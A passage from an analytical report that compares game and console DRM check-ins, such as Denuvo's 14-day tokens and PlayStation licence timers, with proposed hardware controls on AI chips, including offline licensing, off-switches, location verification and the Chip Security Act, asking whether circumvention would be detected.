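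There is less evidence that anyone has removed the 14-day token from a game, although crackers became faster during the year. Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* reported that, over a weekend in early September, voices38 released cracks for five games and another cracker, 0xZeOn, released one for *Far Cry 5*. None of the six games dated from 2026, but voices38 had taken only about a month to crack *Pragmata*, a 2026 game. Van der Sar's list of 26 games that Denuvo accuses voices38 of cracking includes one from 2K, *Mafia: The Old Country*, which was not among the games reported to have the token.

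According to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*, 2K's next basketball game, *NBA 2K27*, apparently came out in August 2026 without Denuvo, for the first time in several years. 2K may have decided that Denuvo was no longer worth the price. It may also need Denuvo less, since large parts of an *NBA 2K* game require 2K's servers anyway.

A check can be worth paying for even if it lasts only a few weeks. PCGamesN reports that a game can lose up to 20% of its revenue if pirates crack it within a week of release, and Notebookcheck says that some publishers, such as Square Enix, often remove Denuvo after six months. But the 14-day check came far too late to protect the launches of *NBA 2K26*, which had been on sale for more than half a year, and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, which had been on sale for more than three years.

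### How long a disconnected copy keeps running

An expiry date puts a firm limit on offline use if the check and the clock are both reliable. Suppose a game obtains a new 14-day token only when the old one expires, as VGC describes, and the player's connection fails at a random moment. The time left on the token is then equally likely to be anything from zero to 14 days, so the game stops after 7 days on average and 14 at most.

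The average time left is longer if the program renews its token early. If a token lasts *L* days and the program renews it every *R* days, a computer cut off at a random moment has between *L* − *R* and *L* days left, with an average of *L* − *R*/2. For a Windows computer with a 180-day activation and weekly renewals, the average is 176.5 days.

The average matters mainly for honest users, who don't choose when their connection fails. Someone who plans to break the rule offline can get a fresh token just before disconnecting and have the full period. The maker can therefore help honest users by renewing tokens early, without giving pirates more time. If a game renewed its 14-day token every day, an honest player would always have at least 13 days left, while a pirate would still have no more than 14.

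The table compares several designs and shows the effect of a one-day server failure. It assumes that everyone uses the program daily and that their tokens expire on different days.

| Design | Average time left after a random disconnection | Longest time offline | Users locked out by the end of a one-day server failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent connection | None | None | All |
| 24-hour token, renewed at expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | All |
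| 14-day token, renewed at expiry | 7 days | 14 days | About 7% |
| 14-day token, renewed daily | 13.5 days | 14 days | None |
| 180-day token, renewed weekly | 176.5 days | 180 days | None |

A pirate who can hold the clock back, as DenuvOwO's supposed representative described, escapes every limit that depends on a stored token. To prevent this, the maker needs a clock the user cannot change, such as one in a protected part of the hardware. However, this kind of clock can cause other problems when it fails, as some PlayStation owners discovered.

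### Two disputed console timers

Microsoft planned a much shorter limit for the Xbox One. On 6 June 2013 it announced that owners would be able to play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour when playing their games on another console. The plan would also have let people play an installed game without its disc, so without a check-in an owner could have sold the disc and kept playing.

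After an angry public reaction, Microsoft dropped the requirement on 19 June. Don Mattrick, who ran the Xbox business, wrote that owners would have to connect only once, to set up a new console. In return, they would have to keep the disc in the drive while playing, where it could serve as proof of ownership without a server.

At the E3 trade fair that June, Sony took advantage of Microsoft's trouble by promising that its own new console "won't require you to check-in online", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sony rolls out 30-day online DRM check-in for PlayStation digital games* (2026). In April 2026, PlayStation owners noticed a 30-day countdown on games they had just bought from Sony's online shop. Many concluded that they would have to connect every 30 days or lose access, and PlayStation Support's chatbots told several users that this was the policy.

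Sony then contradicted the chatbots. TechRadar's *Sony clarifies ongoing PlayStation DRM issue* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the console must confirm a game's licence online once, "after which no further check-ins are required". On this account, the timer is a form of one-time activation with a grace period. A console that goes offline permanently after the confirmation can keep playing the game, and Sony receives no further information from it.

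TechRadar reports a suspicion that Sony was trying to stop refund abuse, in which a buyer gets a refund and immediately disconnects the console to keep the game. Sony did not give this reason, but it would fit the design. A temporary licence would cover the period when a refund was likely, and a later check-in would confirm that the sale still stood. A buyer who took the refund and stayed offline would lose the game within 30 days, without Sony having to identify them.

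The statement did not address one owner's report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that a game with the timer became unplayable when the console's clock battery died. Without the correct time, the console cannot check whether a temporary licence has expired. Blocking the game prevents people from escaping the deadline by removing the battery, but it also locks out customers whose battery has worn out. It is unclear whether this still happens once the console has completed its single check.

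### Expiring licences for data-centre processors

NVIDIA uses expiring licences for some of the software that runs on its data-centre processors. One example is vGPU, which divides a graphics processor among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one). Each virtual machine leases a licence from a server for a limited time. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, the lease lasts one day and the virtual machine renews it after 20% of that time, or every 4.8 hours. If a renewal fails, 19.2 hours remain to restore the connection.

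A virtual machine without a licence starts at full performance, but after 20 minutes NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the processor, begins to restrict it. According to the documentation, the driver caps the frame rate, eventually at three frames per second, and limits the processor's resources, which may prevent some applications from working properly. An office worker using a virtual desktop would notice the low frame rate almost at once. The resource limits matter more to someone using the processor for calculations, who might not care about the frame rate.

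Customers can use a licence server that NVIDIA hosts or run one in their own data centre. For a local server, an administrator can download the purchased licences from NVIDIA's website and install them by hand, so the server never needs to connect to NVIDIA. This suits organisations that isolate their machines for security. NVIDIA then knows how many licences the customer has downloaded, but the frequent check-ins go to a computer that the customer controls. Hobbyists have written imitations of this local server, as others did for Microsoft's KMS host.

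NVIDIA's vGPU licence restricts only the software for sharing a processor. The chip itself has no expiry date, and a customer can generally run computing work on a whole processor without the licence. NVIDIA's practice is good evidence that data-centre operators will tolerate short leases and frequent renewals, at least when they run the licence server themselves. It provides little evidence about how well a lease would withstand an owner determined to get around it, because most of NVIDIA's customers are businesses subject to contracts and audits.

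### What the maker learns when a program stops

When a token expires, the program stops, and the publisher sees only that no renewal reached its server. Suppose 100,000 people have 14-day tokens for a basketball game and 30,000 of them don't renew in a given month. Most have probably lost interest, and some are travelling or have bought another computer. If 300 have switched to a pirated copy, they make up 1% of the missing renewals, and the publisher can't distinguish them from the rest.

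Most pirates would not show up even as a missing renewal, because they never bought the game and so the server never issued them a token that could lapse. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report guessed that 2K wanted to measure its losses by recording the internet addresses of copies that failed the new check. This could catch a poorly made bypass that still contacts the server, but a bypass that answers every request on the player's own computer would send nothing to record.

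Denuvo learned of the cracks mainly because the pirates published them. It sued voices38 in a federal court in California on 14 September 2026. According to Van der Sar, the complaint names Reddit as one of the cracker's release channels and lists a Reddit account, a Discord user ID and seven profiles on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Crackers usually have to buy a game before cracking it, which leaves payment details with the shop. Denuvo hopes these details will reveal who voices38 is.

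The lawsuit did not name DenuvOwO, but the group disbanded about two weeks later, after bypassing the protection in more than 60 games, according to Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026). TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) said that a member had cited concern about legal action. If that was why it disbanded, fear of a court case stopped a group that the 14-day check apparently had not. Others may carry on with the method, as a forum user cited by Sobiraj believed that every release contained the bypass's source code.

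Denuvo could follow these leads only because the pirates wanted other people to use their work. If someone had defeated the check on one computer and told nobody, Denuvo would have had no announcement to read and no accounts to trace.

### Honest users who lose access

Expiry affects every legitimate copy, but people who use a working bypass have no deadline. VGC gives the example of someone who wants to play on a Steam Deck, a portable gaming computer, while away from home. If the token renews only at expiry and the player leaves at a random moment for ten days without internet, the game has a 71% chance of stopping during the trip, and the player loses 3.6 of the ten days on average. Andreh made a similar point about buyers with unreliable connections.

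A server failure can lock out many customers at once. In March 2010, attackers flooded the publisher Ubisoft's servers with traffic and kept some players out of *Assassin's Creed II*, a single-player game that required a constant connection, for several hours. In November 2021, some buyers could not start several games that used Denuvo, reportedly because Denuvo's maker had let a domain name expire.

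An earlier failure at Microsoft shows that a server can do more harm by returning wrong results than by returning none. The Windows Genuine Advantage service checked whether copies of Windows were legitimate. On 24 August 2007, staff mistakenly put unfinished software on its live servers, which began to reject valid copies of Windows XP and Windows Vista. Microsoft repaired activation of new copies within half an hour, but the separate check on copies already in use kept failing until the next day, for about 19 hours in total. Vista computers that failed the check lost some features, including the transparent window design. Microsoft said fewer than 12,000 computers were affected.

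Alex Kochis, who managed the service, objected to calling this an outage. He explained that a computer passed the check automatically if it could not reach the servers, so switching them off would have harmed nobody. The computers lost features because the servers responded and wrongly identified them as counterfeit. Passing computers that cannot reach the servers protects honest customers, but it also lets pirates pass by blocking the connection. With 2K's token, by contrast, customers whose tokens run out while Denuvo's servers are not responding cannot play, even if they bought the game legitimately.

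Buyers may also not know that a program has such a requirement, in which case they can't prepare for it by connecting before a journey. Techdirt criticised 2K for adding the 14-day check in an update to games that people had already bought, and relayed complaints that neither the games' Steam pages nor their licence agreements properly disclosed it. In an earlier case, DSOGaming reported that the store page for *NBA 2K25* mentioned Denuvo only after the game had gone on sale, and accused 2K of misleading buyers on purpose.

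Lockouts last longest when a maker closes its servers for good. Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, a racing game from 2014, on 31 March 2024. People could play its campaign alone, but the game needed a constant connection, so even copies on disc stopped working. A maker can avoid this by issuing a final update that removes the check, but it must do so while it still has staff who understand the program and a server where customers can download the update. After players protested, Ubisoft promised offline modes for *The Crew 2* and *The Crew Motorfest* but did not restore the original game.

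## What proposals for AI chips would have the chip report

Several proposals for governed AI chips reuse techniques that console and software makers have relied on, such as signed licences, usage limits and device certificates. The proposals differ in what would happen if an owner broke the mechanism in a chip and never connected the chip to a network again. Under some designs, a regulator would eventually notice that an expected message had not arrived, but under others nobody would find out about the tampering.

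### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. Two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation, outlined the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that makers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip.

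The owner first sends the regulator the chips' identification numbers. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip and signs it with its private key. The file contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

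When the chip starts, it checks that the licence carries the chip's own number and a licence number higher than any it has used before. It also checks that the allowance makes sense and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. The chip then records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

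The meter counts work, not days, so turning back a clock, as pirates reportedly did with Denuvo's 14-day tokens, would not help. But a chip that is switched off uses none of its licences, so there is no date by which every chip must have requested a new one. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests the regulator could require proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before issuing more.

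"Offline" means a licence can reach the chip without a live connection. If chips are cut off from outside networks, their owner can apply for a licence by email or through a web portal and carry the files to the machines, much as people once activated Windows by telephone. The regulator still hears from the owner regularly, so offline licensing is a form of check-in, even though the chip never contacts anyone.

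The design depends mainly on two hardware features. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, as well as older signed firmware that lacks the licence check. It also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to store its identity and its record of used licences. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip has both features, but does not show how much of the protected memory is free. Petrie thinks there might be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip had 100 and used one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use.

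Petrie considers three other features useful but less important: signed reports from the chip about its firmware and licence use, duplicate meters, and packaging that reveals tampering. Without the reports, a regulator would learn very little from a broken chip. Licence applications for it might stop, but the regulator could not tell why, as with a software licence that nobody renews.

A careful owner would keep applying for licences anyway. The regulator's records would then look normal, because an emailed list of chip numbers does not show what state the chips are in. Signed reports would make this pretence harder, unless the owner had also obtained the signing key. Petrie also recommends unannounced inspections, after which the regulator could refuse licences for any missing chips.

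### Embedded off-switches

A firmware lock depends on a few components, and an attacker with laboratory equipment may need to defeat only one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks.

Each block performs a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops if it has not received recent authorisation. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for a single use, and the owner passes it to the authoriser, which signs a licence that works only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. If the allowance runs out, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

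This is a dead man's switch, in which the chip stops when authorisations stop, so nobody has to send it an order to shut down. Petrie chose this approach because an order might never reach a chip that was shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Licences would last for days, giving an honest owner time to repair a broken connection or send the data by satellite or on a storage device.

An attacker would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose the attacker must defeat all 10,000 blocks on a chip and has a 99.9% chance of defeating each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking the chip is about one in 22,000. But a design mistake shared by every block could let an attacker defeat them all at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

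Ten thousand of the blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an H100. But makers would have to design them into new chips, which takes years. Petrie thought firmware licences could be ready within one year.

The off-switches make a successful break less likely but no easier to notice, because a block cannot send an alert. Petrie suggests adding circuits that reset the allowance when they detect an attempt to disturb the chip's voltage, which would stop the chip without alerting anyone outside.

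In the main design, the blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to steal, but the blocks also cannot sign reports. A nonce is a random number, so the authoriser apparently could not tell whether it came from a registered chip or a smuggled one. Petrie does not cover how authorisers should decide whom to approve, and mentions a tamper-resistant log of each block's activity only as future work. Even without a log, the nonces from one chip amount to about 10 kilobytes, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may object to letting that much data out.

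If someone defeated the blocks, the chip could run indefinitely. The authoriser would at most notice that requests for that chip had stopped, as with offline licensing.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

For export controls, the question is instead which country a chip is in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways of finding out and favours timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal.

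A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time for the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip in kilometres is therefore at most

*d* ≤ 300 · *t* / 2

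A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server it is communicating with, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The real distance is usually much shorter. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 100 km. Detours and delays in network equipment mean the chip is closer still.

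A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the landmark, though a slow one could come from a chip nearby or on another continent. A fast enough reply can show that the chip is not in a forbidden country. If the nearest forbidden territory is 1,000 km from the landmark, any reply that arrives in less than 6.7 milliseconds must come from outside forbidden territory.

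IAPS puts the precision of delay measurements at about 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. But people can fake GPS signals with equipment that costs about $200, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls. A recent test suggests that delay can work well at the scale of a country. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), 169 internet probes placed a server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

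A reply shows only where the private key is, so someone who had extracted the key could use it to answer from a permitted country while the chip worked elsewhere. To address this, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that chips be identified by measurable quirks of their hardware. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests.

If a chip does not reply, the landmark cannot take a measurement. IAPS lists chips that have never reported, or have stopped reporting, among those that regulators should treat as suspicious. The regulator would know when a chip last replied and roughly where it was then, but not where it had gone or whether it still worked. The regulator would also need a register of chips, because it could not notice a missing reply from a chip it did not know existed.

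A single chip that stops reporting could easily have failed. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips that have something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. If 400 of the 1,000 chips in one shipment stopped reporting in the same week, hardware failure would be an unlikely explanation.

A chip that cannot confirm its location keeps working unless its maker adds what IAPS calls region locking, which disables or slows the chip. A location check cannot detect that an owner has removed some other limit from a chip if the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

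### Flexible guarantees, with and without proofs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a family of designs, only some of which have the chip send reports. Every design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which can examine everything going in or out and sign statements about it. If the enclosure detects tampering, a separate system erases the secret keys. It can also be set to blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

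David Dalrymple, who came up with the concept, originally wanted the devices to enforce rules that many countries had agreed on and send nothing back to any authority. Nobody would need to know who owned a device or where it was, which would protect owners' privacy, but no authority would find out if someone defeated a device.

The 2025 report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that this vision was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intentions and nobody could justify trusting a new device to be free of flaws before it was in wide use. The report therefore predicts that occasional physical inspections will be needed, which require a register of owners and locations.

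The report also describes versions in which the owner sends proofs to someone else. Guarantee processors sign a receipt for each piece of work and combine these receipts into a broader statement, such as a proof that a training run stayed under a limit. An owner might send the statement voluntarily or because a government demanded it, but in nearly all versions the device would not force the owner to send it.

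Owners can also prove that they have not done something by accounting for everything their chips did. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its receipts cover only 690,000 hours, including idle time, 30,000 are unexplained, equivalent to about 42 chips running all month. This gap would give an inspector a good reason to visit, though it would not show what those chips had done. A chip whose keys had been erased would add to the gap because it could no longer sign receipts. An attacker who got the keys out before the enclosure erased them could sign false receipts and fill the gap.

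Some versions limit how long a chip can run without outside contact. For example, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or held a current licence. When the licence expired, the chip could stop completely or continue with a few permitted tasks, such as running approved models. In another version of the location check, the chip uses anonymous signals to measure its own distance from a landmark. This gives the owner more privacy, but the landmark would not detect that a particular chip had stopped sending requests.

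A limit enforced entirely on the chip, such as the cap on fast links between chips mentioned earlier, needs no licence, landmark or proof. It also never expires, so a disconnected chip keeps working even if someone has removed the cap, and nobody outside can tell whether they have.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law, the US Chip Security Act, is about location. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

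The chip itself would not necessarily have to report anything, because the definition includes physical security as well as software, firmware and hardware, and periodic inventories at the customer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip.

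The choice would affect how soon the government learned that a chip was missing, or whether it learned at all. If a chip had to answer a signal every day, its absence would show within a day. An inspector would discover the absence at the next visit. If the government relied on signed statements, a company that had smuggled the chip could sign a false one. Rehman, who says the post is not deeply researched, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could move evidence before the inspectors arrived.

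The bill does not call for an off-switch. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund supports the bill, and its page *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. If the final text includes the clause, the Act will require a way to detect smuggling but not a way to stop a smuggled chip from working.

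In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add this and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Political Wire relayed news that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach the three bills. The Act was not yet law, and Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill.

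Since 19 November 2026, a related rule has required overseas data centres to have a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the limit as 12 million points on the government's measure of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The chips do not check for this licence, so they run whether or not the data centre has one.

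### What NVIDIA offers

NVIDIA has opposed built-in controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

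NVIDIA prefers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators install themselves. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Standard, December 2025) described it as an optional software update that could use signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in. TechRound reported NVIDIA's statement that it could not control or interfere with a machine running the software.

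The software sends NVIDIA data such as temperature, power use and errors, and does not change the machine's settings. Once a day, or on demand, the chip also signs measurements of its own configuration, and an NVIDIA server compares them with expected values to check the chip's integrity. This check works on NVIDIA's two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, send the data but do not support the check.

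On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those NVIDIA has sold. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) noted that NVIDIA had given no start date and cited an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

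If a neocloud's chip stopped reporting, the next daily check would not arrive, but the chip would keep running. NVIDIA describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. It also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which could establish whether a chip that stopped reporting had broken down or disappeared. The new requirement does not cover other customers. If one of them diverted a chip, that chip might never have reported, so NVIDIA would have no break in reporting to investigate.

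### The designs compared

In the table, "result of silence" means what happens to a disconnected chip whose mechanism still works. The last column covers a chip whose owner has broken the mechanism and never connects it again.

| Design | Nearest console or software counterpart | Need to connect | Result of silence | What a maker or regulator learns about a broken chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Windows activation by telephone, but with a limit on use | No live connection, but the owner must keep obtaining licences | Chip halts when its allowance runs out | Applications stop, unless the owner keeps applying |
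| Embedded off-switches | Short vGPU leases | Owner must send out nonces and bring back licences | Chip halts, probably within days | Requests stop, with no alarm |
| Location check by signal delay | Console check-in using a device certificate | Live connection | Chip keeps running unless it has a region lock | Its last confirmed area and the date its replies stopped |
| Flexible guarantees, original silent version | Signature check on an offline console | None for reporting | Chip keeps running under its rules | Nothing |
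| Flexible guarantees with proofs | Google's remote checks on its data-centre chips | Owner sends proofs when they are due | Chip may halt if it needs an update or licence | Proofs are missing or chip-hours are unexplained |
| Local cap on links between chips | Lock chip in the Nintendo Entertainment System | None | Chip keeps running under the cap | Nothing |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | Switch error reports combined with a daily device token | Live connection | Chip keeps running | Daily reports stop, if the chip ever sent them |

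## How far the console record applies to AI chips

If an owner circumvented a local cap on links between chips, or the original silent version of flexible guarantees, a regulator would learn nothing about it. The console record gives reason to worry about such designs. Console makers detected modified consoles mainly when those consoles reconnected, and owners who gained little from connecting could avoid detection by staying offline. An AI chip can do valuable work without contacting its maker, so circumvention of a silently enforced rule could also go undetected. Some steps of this argument are better supported than others.

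### Where console makers looked

The documented bans of Xbox 360, 3DS and Switch consoles all depended on a connection to the maker's servers. But console makers had no other practical way to detect circumvention. They did not try inspections, so the bans can't show how well inspections would have worked.

Console makers also learned that a lock had failed when pirates published their methods and tools. A government laboratory that broke the lock on an AI chip would have strong reasons to keep this secret, so the chip maker may not get even this warning.

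### How many owners stayed offline

Nobody has counted the owners of modified consoles who stayed offline, but that number matters less for AI chips. If a few thousand people pirate games offline, the maker loses some sales. A rule on AI chips might exist to stop a single unapproved training run, which one owner with several thousand chips could carry out. It is therefore enough to know that an owner can go undetected by staying offline, and the console record shows this.

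### What an AI chip loses offline

An offline console loses multiplayer games, the shop and, over time, most new releases. A chip that trains AI models needs electricity, cooling, data and fast links to other chips in the building, none of which comes from its maker's network. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists military systems, industrial controls and sensitive government installations as settings where AI may run without a lasting outside connection. A cloud company needs the internet to reach its customers, but it can stay online without contacting the chip maker, just as PlayStation owners could download games from Overdrive without contacting Sony.

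Smuggling provides some evidence that chips remain valuable without their maker's help. According to the same paper, the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the destination. If each chip cost $30,000, the network smuggled about 5,300 of them. The final users could hardly have counted on NVIDIA's warranty or technical support, so they presumably expected the chips to be useful without either. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes the smuggling as large-scale, so this case was not isolated.

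The owner of an AI chip has some reasons to deal with the maker, such as new drivers, security fixes and spare parts. But an owner can carry new drivers into an isolated data centre on a storage device, and existing software will keep running without them. The owner probably has much less reason to reconnect than someone who bought a console to play with friends.

### A mining limit on graphics cards

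NVIDIA has already tried a rule of this kind on its own processors. In February 2021 it announced that a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would run at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers. The next month it mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, released software that restored full mining speed on cards with the limit.

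A graphics card with NVIDIA's mining limit resembles a governed AI chip more closely than any console does, because miners earned money from the cards without needing NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA could learn that the limit had failed because NiceHash advertised its software to attract customers. A mining company that had found the same method a year earlier and kept it secret could have used it on thousands of cards, and we can't tell whether any did. Still, the limit was a modest commercial measure, and NVIDIA did not design it to withstand a determined government.

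### What CNAS and Rohlf took from locked devices

The CNAS report on governable chips uses everyday locked devices as evidence that its proposals can work. Its examples include the iPhone, Google's data centres and multiplayer games that rely on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating. An expert interviewed in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* says that the security processor AMD developed for general use grew at least partly out of technology found mainly in the Xbox One and PlayStation 4. But the expert adds that console makers can impose stricter protections because they don't have to support other companies' devices. AI servers combine parts from many suppliers, so they are probably closer to PCs in this respect.

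Rohlf (2024) made a less hopeful comparison in April of that year, between the proposals and digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and games. Rohlf thought the CNAS report gave good examples of the track record of similar technology. They included a counter-example, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that had largely held up against attack in recent years. But Rohlf argued that anyone trying to escape export controls would invest far more than people who jailbreak phones. A mechanism on an AI chip would therefore have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value, and its designers should assume that an adversary will find and use any flaw.

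The iPhone example is also limited because outsiders know only about the breaks that attackers published or investigators discovered. A government that could open the Secure Enclave would gain most by keeping that secret. A lack of publicly known breaks is therefore good evidence that hobbyists and independent researchers have failed, but much weaker evidence that intelligence agencies have. The same is true of any console lock that appears to have survived for years.

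The CNAS report accepts that existing commercial locks are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand, and it recommends a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips. It also distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A lock that would be useless against a military laboratory might be adequate for a cloud company in an allied country, which might cheat a little if nobody looked but could not survive a scandal.

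Rohlf and CNAS therefore agree that existing protections need to be much stronger, and disagree mainly about how much that would help. The console record can't settle this disagreement, because console makers were protecting game sales and spent accordingly. But if Rohlf is right that someone will break the locks, it matters more whether anyone would notice.

### Attackers with more money and more to gain

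Ansari sorts possible attackers into three groups. Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for mistakes in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them, could also attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage as the chip verifies a licence. Governments with specialised laboratories could open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

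Console pirates mostly had the skills of the first two groups but far less money at stake than owners of AI chips. Someone who modifies a console saves a few hundred dollars on games. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each costs $300 million, so its owner could afford a long research project to get around a restriction on the chips.

How many chips that money can free depends on whether one discovery works on every chip. Suppose developing an attack costs $5 million. If it then takes $100 of work per chip, freeing 10,000 chips costs $6 million, or 2% of their price. If every chip has its own secret that takes $20,000 to extract, the total is $205 million, or 68% of their price. Rohlf's main design requirement is therefore that the cost of defeating the mechanism should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Ansari thinks attacks that rely on circuit editing meet this requirement,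 because even a very capable government could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time.

A government could avoid this expense by tampering during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run had the same hidden weakness. This would be especially hard to detect because an inspector would have no untouched chip from the same run for comparison.

State backing also removes the threat of legal action, which worked on some pirates. Gary Bowser went to prison for his part in Team Xecuter, and the group that bypassed Denuvo's protection disbanded soon after Denuvo sued another cracker. A chip maker cannot expect a court to stop a foreign government's laboratory or a company that the government protects.

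Isolated data centres make circumvention harder for the regulator to detect, because their owners may have good security reasons to be offline. As with consoles, when more honest owners stay offline, the regulator can infer less from the fact that any one owner is offline.

### Fewer machines in known buildings

Other differences would help the regulator. Console makers sold tens of millions of machines through shops, often without learning the buyers' names. Data-centre chips are fewer and far more expensive, and companies usually buy them in bulk. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the advanced chips these proposals cover. A regulator could therefore register each chip at the factory and track it to its first buyer.

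Resale would make such a register less reliable, since the smugglers' false papers were meant to hide the change of owner or destination. But a missing AI chip, unlike a missing console, is worth investigating. NVIDIA is also adding staff for this kind of work. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that NVIDIA was looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, who would report to both the chief executive and the board.

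Large clusters are difficult to hide because they use so much power. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Ansari describes how electricity records can reveal large AI installations and infrared images can pick up their heat. These methods could find an undeclared data centre, but they would be little help in detecting that the owner of a declared one had removed a limit, because power use might not change. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would raise false alarms.

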